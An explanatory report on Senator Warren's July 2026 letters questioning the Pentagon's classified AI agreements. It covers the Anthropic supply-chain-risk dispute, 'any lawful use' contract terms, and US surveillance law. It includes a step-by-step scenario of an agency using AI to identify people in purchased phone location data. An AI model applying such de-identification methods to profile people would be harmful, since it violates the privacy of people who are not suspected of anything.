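# Senator Warren's July 2026 letters on the Pentagon's classified AI contracts

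## What led to the letters?

On July 6, 2026, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the heads of seven technology companies about artificial intelligence on the US military's classified computer networks. She asked for the full text of the companies' agreements with the Pentagon to supply the technology, and for the limits those agreements place on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Warren sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, where Democrats were in the minority that summer. The Pentagon had announced the agreements on May 1, and Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth that it had since given no details of them except that they allow all "lawful operational use" of the technology.

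The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense. President Trump gave it the additional name Department of War by executive order in September 2025, so its 2026 papers carry that name. A formal change also requires an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). Besides Hegseth, the most important official here is Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Michael, whom Fortune (2026) described as a Silicon Valley executive turned Trump official, led the talks with Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and later defended the Pentagon's side in interviews and sworn statements.

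### The 2025 prototype contracts

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), since renamed the Super Intelligence Office, began buying directly from the leading AI developers in the summer of 2025. On July 14 it announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of steps by itself instead of answering one question at a time. The Pentagon did not name the missions, though it had earlier expressed interest in using AI for intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

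The $200 million figure that appears in nearly every account of these contracts was a limit on spending. OpenAI received its award a month before the joint announcement, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon legally committed just under $2 million at signing, about one percent of the limit. The recorded total was the same in March 2026, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record, which also lists an extension to June 2027.

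The type of contract matters more than the money. OpenAI's award was an "other transaction agreement", a Pentagon contract outside the standard federal procurement rules. Anthropic's was too, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), an analysis by a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University. A standard contract has default clauses and a default dispute process, which anyone can look up. The parties to an other transaction agreement negotiate both, so an outsider has to see the text to know the limits on use. Some records of the military's work with the four developers came out in September 2026 in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which drew on documents that The Intercept had sued to obtain.

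Anthropic had a head start on the other three. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024 through Palantir, a defense software contractor, and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. These dates come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's later lawsuit and the fullest dated account of the dispute. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the civilian product's but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While that policy was in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the court found no sign that anyone at the Pentagon had objected to the restrictions. According to Ma's *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (2026),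 Claude was the only AI model authorized for classified settings at the start of 2026, though Fortune had called it one of a few.

### The January 2026 memo

The disagreement between the Pentagon and Anthropic began over an unclassified system. In the fall of 2025 they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's general-purpose AI platform. Hegseth launched the platform on December 9 with Google's Gemini (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of every version of Claude. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

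Hegseth then turned the Pentagon's bargaining position into policy. He issued three memos on January 9, 2026, including one on AI strategy, and followed them with a speech on January 12, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors. Most of the AI memo (Department of War, 2026) is about speed. Hegseth ordered seven flagship projects, including one to develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". He wanted the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly board that could waive any requirement not in statute. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which a model reliably does what people intend.

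Two sentences near the end damaged the relationship with Anthropic. In one, Hegseth directed the under secretary for acquisition to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The deadline was July 8, two days after Warren sent her letters. Under the "any lawful use" standard, the military may use a supplier's AI for anything the law does not forbid, and the supplier sets no further limits. In the other sentence, he wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

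Tillipman interprets the second sentence as applying to the technical controls a supplier keeps around its model, as well as to the contract. Engineers call these controls the safety stack, and they include trained refusals, classifiers that flag forbidden requests, and monitoring of use. The wording allows this interpretation but does not quite require it. A usage policy is a written document, but Hegseth was describing the models he wanted, and a model that refuses a lawful order because of its maker's policy would not meet his requirement, regardless of what the contract permits.

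In February, Michael gave a different justification, unrelated to speed. He told reporters that Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, so a company that adds its own rules is making public policy without a mandate, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*. He also said "We want guardrails," provided they suit military work, and gave the example of a drone swarm closing on a base faster than people can react. His argument about who should decide is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much existing law forbids, since "any lawful use" rules out only what is already illegal.

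### The break with Anthropic

Michael traces the rupture to early January, when US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Afterwards Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had involved Claude. Anthropic has called the question routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. In the interview that Ma reported, Michael said he was alarmed that a guardrail or refusal might stop the software in the middle of the next fight. He raised this with Hegseth, and the leadership realized that it depended on a single supplier and had no alternative ready.

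Michael also recalled, in a sworn declaration, a meeting on December 4, 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. If his account is accurate, the fear of a delay in combat had some basis. Anthropic denied ever seeking a say in military operations, and the District Court found no evidence that it had tried to impose any restriction beyond its usage policies.

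By February the talks had narrowed to the two exceptions. On February 26, Anthropic's chief executive argued for both in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), citing reliability for one and civil liberties for the other.

A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Amodei wrote that such weapons may prove critical to national defense, but he objected to running them with current AI models, which he considered too unreliable. He described partly autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, as vital.

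Domestic mass surveillance means collecting or analyzing data on large numbers of people in the United States who are not individually under suspicion. Amodei's main example was records of Americans' movements or web browsing that an agency can buy without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model can combine them into a picture of anyone's life, for millions of people at once. Incidental collection occurs when an agency gathers Americans' data during surveillance of someone else. Warren's July letter conflates the two by describing purchased datasets as incidental collection. The difference matters when reading any contract that bans only "intentional" surveillance. Neither the law nor the known contract language offers one agreed definition of these terms.

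On the evening of February 26, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied part of what Anthropic feared. In a post quoted in ASIS's *Anthropic Refusal*, he wrote that the Pentagon did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement and was asking only to use Claude "for all lawful purposes". If both sides meant what they wrote, their dispute over weapons was about who would write down the limit and who could later change it.

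On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and might also invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused, saying the threats contradicted each other because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing six months for a phase-out at agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later and made it formal on March 3.

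A supply chain risk designation is a finding under procurement law that a supplier endangers national security, and the government uses it to exclude the supplier's products from its systems. The statute that Hegseth cited in one of his two letters to Anthropic defines the danger as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". No American company had received the label before. In his supporting memo, Michael justified the designation on the grounds that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, wanted an approval role in operations, questioned the use of its technology during active operations, and grown hostile in the press. Anthropic received the letters on March 4, and the next day Amodei (2026) announced a court challenge in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. While the case continued, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off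 Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Claude. In October, former officials asked a federal appeals court to reconsider a ruling in the case, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*.

The Pentagon was already arranging replacements. xAI had reached a deal for classified systems by February 23, the day before Hegseth's ultimatum. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of Hegseth's post on February 27, after a few days of negotiation, and amended it by March 2 following a public backlash. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had been "rushed". Michael wanted every developer on the "same exact terms" because he needed backup suppliers.

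Warren first wrote about the subject on March 23, in letters to Hegseth and Altman. Warren (2026) asked Hegseth to justify the designation and hand over the contract language he had offered to Anthropic and OpenAI, and gave him until April 6 to respond. In her July letter she cited that request and wrote of the Pentagon's "continued refusal" to give answers.

### The May 1 agreements

On the morning of May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to run their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. A few hours later, Michael's office posted that Oracle had joined (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The Department of War's official text, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, now names all eight. The list includes xAI as part of SpaceX, which had absorbed it.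 Anthropic was absent, and Michael told CNBC that day that it remained a supply chain risk (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026).

Some of the eight companies develop AI models, while Michael said Microsoft and Amazon Web Services joined as infrastructure companies. He also described "open source" suppliers as a new effort for the Pentagon. Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA, is one of them. The more exact term is "open-weight," which means the developer hands over the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Whoever has them can run and alter the model without the developer.

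The agreements cover the Pentagon's Impact Levels 6 and 7. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* explains that Impact Levels are security grades for cloud computing systems under the Defense Information Systems Agency. Level 6 handles information classified up to secret, and Level 7 supports "highly restricted data", according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Breaking Defense calls Level 7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Martin describes both levels as stopping at secret, which is probably a mistake, since that would leave no difference between them.

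In its announcement, the Pentagon said the deals were for "lawful operational use", and Oracle (2026) wrote "for lawful use" in its own press release. Warren treats this wording as the "any lawful use" standard of the January memo. She is very likely right, because Hegseth had ordered that language into all such contracts and the 180-day period still had two months left. But these phrases come from public announcements, and the Pentagon quoted no clause from any of the eight agreements.

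The Pentagon's stated aim was to prevent "vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. Michael told CNBC that relying on a single partner had been "irresponsible", especially one that "didn't really want to work with us" on the Pentagon's terms. Warren suspected a further motive, citing a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give up its reservations. The two explanations could both be true, because having eight suppliers protects the Pentagon against losing any one of them and also gives it more leverage over a ninth.

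The Pentagon did not give deployment dates or prices, or say whether the eight companies had accepted identical terms. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract while others were still settling the details. The announcement's only figures were for GenAI.mil, which more than 1.3 million personnel had used in five months, entering tens of millions of prompts. Those figures show that military personnel use AI heavily for unclassified work. Warren objected that they measure only quantity, and they are unrelated to what the eight companies had agreed to allow on the classified networks.

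## What did Warren ask, and of whom?

Warren sent her letters on the night of Monday, July 6, according to an NBC News report quoted by Political Wire. Warren (2026) asked Hegseth ten numbered questions, several with sub-questions. Her joint letter to the seven companies had eleven questions and was addressed to six chief executives and to Larry Ellison, Oracle's executive chairman and chief technology officer. Hegseth and the companies had until July 20 to answer.

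Warren asked Hegseth to reply in unclassified form "to the maximum extent practicable" so that his answers could inform Congress's work on legislation. She made no such request of the companies, which makes sense because suppliers, unlike the Pentagon, cannot declassify the Pentagon's information.

Warren did not send a July letter to OpenAI, the eighth company in the May 1 announcement. Warren (2026) had already put nine questions to Altman in her letter of March 23. Seven of the eleven questions she sent the companies in July are close copies of ones in that letter, as are several of the paragraphs before them. She probably left OpenAI out for that reason, though she gave none in either July letter. Her questions to Altman concerned the deal that OpenAI made in February and amended in March, so she did not ask the company whether it had accepted new terms for the May announcement, but she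 did ask Hegseth.

Some of the July recipients had received similar questions before. On March 25, six Democratic senators wrote to xAI, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements* (2026). Those companies included four of Warren's seven recipients, counting Google through its parent company, Alphabet. The March letters did not go to NVIDIA, Reflection or Oracle.

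### The twenty-one questions

Warren did not mark which questions she expected to involve secrets, so the last column below is an estimate based on the nature of each question. The question numbers are hers.

| Subject | To Hegseth | To the companies | Could the answer be unclassified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract text | Full terms with all eight companies, changes proposed in negotiation, and differences between companies (1) | The signed agreement and any changes (1); whether it defines an "AI system" (3) | Mostly |
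| Choice of suppliers | Selection, including of Reflection (2); failed talks (3); current or planned talks (4) | None | Yes |
| Scope of use | None | Products supplied (2); uses the company considers lawful (4); uses it expects (5); whether intelligence agencies are included (7) | Partly |
| Surveillance | Contract safeguards (5); bulk and purchased data (7); incidental collection (8) | Use in surveillance systems (6); domestic mass surveillance (8); immigration enforcement (9) | Contract limits, yes; actual operations, often not |
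| Weapons and targeting | Contract safeguards (5); policy on autonomous weapons, and AI in target selection (6) | Lethal autonomous weapons (8) | Policy, yes; tools and methods in use, often not |
| The supplier's control | None | What its cleared staff can see (10); whether it can prevent or end a use (11) | Mostly |
| Choosing and testing models | How the Pentagon matches models to tasks (9); how it compares their accuracy (10) | None | General method, yes; results, perhaps not |

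Warren's request for the contracts themselves matters most, because a company or the Pentagon could answer many of her other questions truthfully without telling her much. For example, she asked the companies whether their agreements allow domestic mass surveillance. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the Pentagon considers such surveillance illegal. A company that accepts this view could answer no, and Warren would still not know whether it counts analyzing purchased phone location data as mass surveillance. To find out, she would need the contract's wording and any definitions.

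Much of that wording is probably not secret. OpenAI published several clauses of its own agreement for classified systems, and The Intercept obtained some earlier contract records through a lawsuit, which Biddle reported on. The Pentagon may still be unable to release the May 1 agreements in full, because annexes on particular systems or missions may be classified and a company may regard its prices and technical arrangements as trade secrets. A redacted copy would still answer much of what Warren asked. Some companies may not have had a final agreement to send her, since Breaking Defense reported that some were still settling details on May 1.

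Warren asked Hegseth for the final texts and the changes proposed during negotiations. She also asked whether all eight companies had accepted identical terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them language that it did not offer Anthropic in February. That last question is the most pointed in either letter, because a yes would mean the Pentagon offered at least one other supplier terms that it withheld from Anthropic before labeling the company a security risk.

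Warren's sub-question about whether OpenAI's terms were the same on May 1 as on February 28 is also flawed. OpenAI announced additional contract language on surveillance on March 2, so the literal answer is almost certainly no, even if nothing changed afterwards. Comparing May 1 with March 2 would have shown whether the spring negotiations changed the terms. Warren knew about the amendment because she had criticized it in her March letter to Altman.

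Warren's question about the definition of an "AI system" matters because the answer could determine how far a restriction reaches. In the clauses that OpenAI published, the limits apply to "the AI System". If another contractor builds a surveillance tool that uses the model for one step of its analysis, the definition may determine whether the limits cover the whole tool or only the model's part in it. In March, Warren asked Altman about the definition and about models integrated into surveillance systems in a single question, but in July she made them separate questions.

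Warren's surveillance questions to Hegseth are more specific than those to the companies. She asked whether the Pentagon uses or plans to use AI to analyze bulk data on Americans or data it has bought, or to select Americans as surveillance targets. She also asked whether it buys bulk commercial data, although she had stated earlier in the letter that it regularly does. The Pentagon could describe its purchasing policy openly, but it would be much less likely to give an unclassified answer about how it selects people for surveillance.

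Warren asked the companies two narrower questions. The first was whether their agreements cover agencies such as the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service. OpenAI had already written publicly that its own deal would require a new agreement for such agencies, which suggests that the other companies could answer the question too. The second was whether their agreements prohibit support for domestic immigration enforcement, including sharing intelligence with the Department of Homeland Security.

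Warren asked whether Hegseth planned to change Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and she asked how the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. The directive is public, so the Pentagon should be able to give an unclassified answer. She also asked which AI tools the military uses in choosing targets and how it checks their output. The Pentagon would have stronger reasons to keep some of those details secret, because US forces had fought in Iran that year.

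The last two questions to the companies concern control after delivery. Warren asked what employees with security clearances can see of the military's queries, data and results, and whether the company can prevent or end a use that its safety staff think crosses a red line. She also asked whether safety and alignment researchers must be "in the loop" beforehand, a phrase taken from OpenAI's description of its own deal. These questions fit some of the seven companies poorly, and a "no" from Oracle or Reflection would mean something different from a "no" from Google. Oracle described its contribution largely as infrastructure on which the Pentagon can run "any model", along with AI features in its business software. Reflection supplies open-weight models, so it may have no technical means of stopping a use, whatever its contract says.

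Warren asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not publicly released a model, and whether officials had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives. These questions about selection should be the easiest for the Pentagon to answer without revealing secrets, though they are also politically awkward. In August, she and other senators complained in *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) that they had failed to get explanations for awards to companies tied to the Trump family.

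Warren asked what the companies can see and stop, but left out a useful question about whom they could tell. Warner's group asked when a company would tell Congress about unlawful use of its product, and whether its contract restricts it from doing so.

### Warren's argument

Warren began her letter to Hegseth by saying that the Pentagon was bringing AI into both everyday work and national security operations at an "alarming" speed. She wrote that it had not explained how it had tested the tools or what safeguards it had put in place.

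Warren argued that the one disclosed limit, that the use must be lawful, rules out little of what worries her. She cited the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, in writing that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. She also wrote that the Pentagon acquires large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. If she is right on both points, a contract limited only by the law lets the military do much of what Anthropic had tried to rule out.

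Warren also doubted that written prohibitions would necessarily help, citing the language OpenAI had published. She told the companies that, according to the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, nothing in OpenAI's terms on autonomous weapons constrains the Pentagon. On surveillance, she quoted an expert, whom her footnote identifies as Tillipman, saying that the government could "drive a truck through" the terms.

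Warren also gave the companies, but not Hegseth, reasons to distrust the people who would interpret the law. She accused Hegseth of "decimating" the offices that work to prevent civilian harm. She cited Trump's remark to senior officers about fighting an "enemy from within", his use of troops in American cities, and his public musing about having the National Guard seize ballot boxes. She wrote that the Pentagon appeared free to use the companies' technology against civilians and civil liberties as long as it could make a plausible case that its conduct was not unlawful, so she demanded the exact wording.

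The point about permissive law is the stronger one, because it holds whoever runs the Pentagon and is enough by itself to make the contract language important. The passages about Trump and Hegseth support a different worry, that officials might not respect the legal limits that do exist. Stricter contract wording would only partly address that danger, because the same officials would be interpreting the contract too. Stricter wording would help mainly where the supplier could detect a breach and act on it.

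Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon policy adviser, took a more favorable view of the deals, calling them "long overdue" in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Much of the work she expected AI to speed up was paperwork, such as forms and briefing notes. She thought the Pentagon had been smart to put "lawful operational use" up front because doing so acknowledged public anxiety. Warren objected to the same phrase because the Pentagon had said almost nothing else. Kahn also cautioned that users need training against automation bias, the tendency to delegate too much to machines.

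Michael believed that elected lawmakers, not suppliers, should set the limits. Warren's argument is partly compatible with this, since Congress can tighten existing law if it is too loose. They disagree about what should happen in the meantime. Warner and his colleagues wrote in March that Congress has the ultimate responsibility, but that companies can reasonably insist on safeguards until it acts. Warren proposed no legislation in either July letter.

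### How well the letters match their sources

The letters contain some errors, and one omission that matters more than any of them.

Warren told the companies that, "according to DoD", they had agreed to "any lawful use". In its May 1 release, the Department of War wrote "lawful operational use", without "any" or "all". Her footnote cites a New York Times report from the same day, which the Miami Herald also published as *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*. The Times attributed "any lawful use" to the Pentagon, so Warren followed her source, but she presented a newspaper's account as an official statement. In her letter to Hegseth, she quoted the release itself but put "all" before the quotation.

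Hegseth's January memo already makes the substance of her claim likely, and Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) adds support. It reported in February that officials refused to compromise on "all lawful use" and that one other lab had told the Pentagon it accepted the standard.

Warren's account of the litigation is wrong. She told Hegseth that the Pentagon was in court with Anthropic "to eliminate previously agreed to contractual limitations" on Claude, and she described the case to the companies as the Pentagon's litigation "against Anthropic". Anthropic is the plaintiff. It sued over its designation as a supply chain risk, as the headline of the article in her footnote shows. The dispute did grow out of those contract limits, but a Pentagon victory would leave the designation in place without removing any clause from a contract.

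Warren cited the same Times report in both letters but left out a claim it attributed to people briefed on the negotiations. They said at least some companies had accepted the Pentagon's overall standard while receiving safeguards "akin to what Anthropic sought" on drones and surveillance. She had reason to be cautious, because the sources were anonymous and the Times had no contract language to show. Still, the claim is the only information in the May 1 press coverage she cited about what the secret terms restrict. It weakens her suggestion that the companies had given Hegseth "free rein", and it would have strengthened her question about whether others got terms that Anthropic did not.

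Warren also left out the Pentagon's stated intentions. The Times reported that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Anthropic's model for autonomous drones or domestic surveillance, though it was reluctant to give firm contractual guarantees. A statement of intent is weaker than a binding limit, which is Warren's underlying point.

Warren also contradicted herself in the letter to the companies. She wrote that nobody can assess the safeguards in an agreement without seeing the full contract, but a page later she wrote that "nothing in this agreement" stops the Pentagon from using the company's tools in weapons that threaten civilians. She reused both passages from her March letter to Altman. In March she had some published clauses to base the second claim on, although she had not seen the full contract then either. In July she applied that claim to seven agreements without quoting a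 clause from any of them.

Warren confused purchased data with incidental collection, which weakens one of her questions. She asked Hegseth whether the contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". He could answer by discussing only Americans' messages collected during surveillance of foreigners, without addressing purchased data. This matters less because she separately asked whether the Pentagon buys such data and analyzes it with AI. But that question is about the Pentagon's practice, and she did not directly ask in either letter whether the contracts restrict the analysis of purchased data.

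Warren's claim that the Pentagon was using the new deals to pressure Anthropic goes a little beyond her evidence, since officials' hope for that result doesn't prove it was the purpose of the negotiations. There is some sign that the fight with Anthropic put pressure on the other companies. In February, one of Axios's unnamed sources acknowledged that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

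### The first coverage

Warren publicized the letters on July 7 in her office's press release, *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026). The release said that she had urged each company to "release the full text" of its contract, but in the letter she had asked the companies only to give her a copy. A company might be willing to show a senator a document that it would not publish. The release was vaguer than the letters about the litigation, and therefore more accurate. It said that the Pentagon was reportedly still seeking to remove contractual restrictions, and did not mention a court case.

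MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, covered the letters that week, mostly by quoting them. It correctly reported that Anthropic had filed the two lawsuits and that the administration defended the designation as a lawful national security measure. It incorrectly said that Warren had requested unclassified answers from both the companies and the Pentagon. The article included no comment from the Pentagon or any of the seven companies about the letters.

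## What would "any lawful use" allow?

Warren told Hegseth that any standard allowing all lawful use "leaves the door wide open" to gross violations of civil liberties and to civilian harm. Whether she is right depends on the activity. The Pentagon needs a court order to wiretap an American at home for intelligence purposes, but its lawyers believe it can buy that person's phone location history without one, as long as the purchase serves an authorized mission. Congress has not banned autonomous weapons, and the most specific limit on them is the Pentagon's own directive.

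The rules also differ in who can change them.

| Rule | What it restricts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches, including most wiretaps without a warrant | Courts, by reinterpreting it |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (1978) | Wiretapping for intelligence inside the United States | Congress |
| Posse Comitatus Act (1878) | Use of troops to enforce civilian law | Congress |
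| Executive Order 12333 (1981) | Intelligence agencies' collection of information about Americans | The president |
| DoD Manual 5240.01 (2016) | The same, in detail, for the Pentagon's intelligence agencies | The defense secretary, with the attorney general's approval |
| DoD Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Autonomy in weapons | The Pentagon's leadership |

The executive branch controls half of these rules. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department opinion that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it, not violated it. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post that draws on readers' research into national security law, raises the same concern about the Pentagon, which can rewrite its own rules at any time.

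Military personnel have to follow Directive 3000.09, but an official who ignored it would not necessarily have broken any statute. In that case, a supplier that had agreed to "any lawful use" might have no grounds for complaint.

### What surveillance law forbids and permits

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches. Agents ordinarily need a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause, to search an American's home, read the contents of a phone or listen to calls inside the country. The protection is weaker for records people have given to a business. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the numbers they dial. The Court limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that police needed a warrant to obtain seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company. Chief Justice John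 Roberts called the decision narrow and wrote that it did not consider collection for national security.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, or FISA, covers wiretapping inside the United States for intelligence purposes. To intercept a particular person's communications there, an agency must show a special court probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power, such as a spy or a member of a terrorist group. Congress passed FISA after Senate investigators exposed years of spying on civil rights leaders and antiwar protesters, some of it by the Army and the National Security Agency (NSA). Deliberate wiretapping outside the statute is a crime, so Warren exaggerates when she describes an open door to this kind of surveillance.

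Agencies also obtain Americans' messages without targeting any American. Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008 and has renewed for limited periods, lets the NSA target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each one. If the NSA targets an engineer in Karachi who emails a cousin in Ohio, it may not target the cousin, but it lawfully acquires the cousin's side of the conversation too. This is called incidental collection because the cousin was not the target, but monitoring foreigners will predictably pick up messages from the Americans they talk to.

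The court approves general procedures for how the NSA keeps and shares such messages. Analysts can later search the stored data for the cousin's name if the search is reasonably likely to turn up foreign intelligence. AI could change this step considerably, because a model could read all the stored data and identify Americans no analyst had thought to search for. It is unclear whether rules written for searches by name would cover that.

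Executive Order 12333, signed by President Ronald Reagan, governs most of the agencies' collection outside the United States. No court approves this collection. The order allows agencies to gather information about Americans only in listed categories and under procedures the attorney general has approved. One category is publicly available information.

The Pentagon's version of those procedures, Manual 5240.01, requires its intelligence agencies to have an authorized mission before they collect information about Americans, and bars them from collecting it solely to monitor speech or other activity that the Constitution protects. But the manual defines "publicly available" to include information that the public can buy, so a database of phone locations can fall into the same category as a newspaper. Some brokers sell mainly to governments, so it is debatable whether their products are public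 in any ordinary sense.

### Why buying data can avoid a warrant

*Carpenter* concerned records that the government had compelled a phone company to hand over, whereas data brokers sell their records willingly. Another federal statute bars phone companies from voluntarily giving the government customer records, but it generally does not cover app makers or the brokers who buy from them. In January 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not interpret *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercially acquired data.

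US agencies, including the Pentagon, have already bought data from brokers who repackage information from advertising marketplaces, according to Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the intelligence agencies have acknowledged that these purchases raise privacy issues. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) points to the lack of federal limits on what the government can do with the data it obtains.

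Michael says the contracts need no extra restriction because the law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, replies that this depends on what counts as mass surveillance. Michael is largely right if the term means intercepting millions of Americans' calls, but largely wrong if it includes buying their location histories and having a model analyze them.

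### From phone records to names

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency suspects that foreign agents are watching a naval base. It buys a year of location records for a million phones in the surrounding city. Each record has a time, coordinates and an advertising identifier (a string of characters that stands for the phone), but no name.

The Pentagon does not consider the purchase a search under the Fourth Amendment. The executive order and the manual require an authorized mission, and counterintelligence is one. The manual also calls for higher-level review when a collection would bring in an unusual amount of Americans' data or especially sensitive data. AI does not change whether the purchase is legal, but it makes the purchase more worthwhile because it can process a dataset too large for people to read.

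The agency then searches the records. In its 2021 letter, the Defense Intelligence Agency said it kept American location data separate and that its staff needed special permission to search it, which they had received five times in two and a half years. This was a meaningful safeguard, but the agency had imposed it on itself. It also works best when searches are rare and a person makes each one, because a single permission could let a model examine every phone in the city.

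Next, the model links phones to people. A phone that spends every night at one address and every weekday at another usually belongs to someone who lives at the first and works at the second. Property records, marketing files and social media posts supply the name. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) found that four points in time and space from a person's location history were enough to single out 95 percent of the 1.5 million people studied.

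No federal statute specifically forbids the government from identifying people in data it has bought. Once the records identify particular Americans, the manual's restrictions on keeping and sharing their information clearly apply. The Privacy Act of 1974 may also apply if the agency starts looking people up by name, although the Act has exemptions for classified records.

A court might go further and treat the linking itself as a search. Baltimore's police had photographed the city from planes, and although people were only dots in the images, the police could follow the dots and work out who they were. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that this required a warrant. But Baltimore had gathered the images itself, and the case did not involve purchased data or an intelligence mission.

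AI makes the biggest difference at this stage. Ordinary software can match a phone to a home address. A language model can also read material such as posts, news stories and club newsletters, decide which of three people with the same name owns the phone, and write a profile. An analyst might need hours to do this for one person, but a model can do it for everyone in the dataset, including the many people nobody suspects of anything. It will also make mistakes, and if it names the wrong owner for one phone in a hundred, the agency will have 10,000 false identifications.

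The agency now asks which of these people behave suspiciously. The manual forbids collecting information solely to monitor protected speech, and the Privacy Act restricts records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. Because of the word "solely", an agency with a genuine counterintelligence purpose could still learn who attended a protest outside the base or prayed at a nearby mosque.

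A judge would normally become involved only if the agency wanted to go beyond the bought data and, for example, read someone's messages. By then the agency could have identified most of the city, and it could use what it had learned to help justify a court order against one person. Everyone else would probably never find out that they had been identified. This example is the strongest support for Warren's claim, because the agency could do nearly all of it without misinterpreting or breaking a rule.

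### The limits on using the military at home

The Pentagon might also want to give the names to the police or immigration authorities. The Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The act does not apply to National Guard troops under a governor's command or to civilian agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security.

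Courts have mainly applied the Posse Comitatus Act to soldiers who directly take part in arresting, searching or similarly compelling civilians. Analyzing data is less direct help. Developments Today's *The Unanswered Question* describes the act's application to intelligence gathering as contested. A separate statute lets the military share information it collects in the normal course of training or operations with civilian police. The Pentagon's privacy rules would still restrict what it could share about Americans, but the act alone probably would not stop it from sending a list of names to Homeland Security.

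Congress has also created exceptions. The most important is the Insurrection Act, under which the president can use troops to suppress a rebellion or to enforce federal law when ordinary means have failed. The president largely decides whether those conditions exist.

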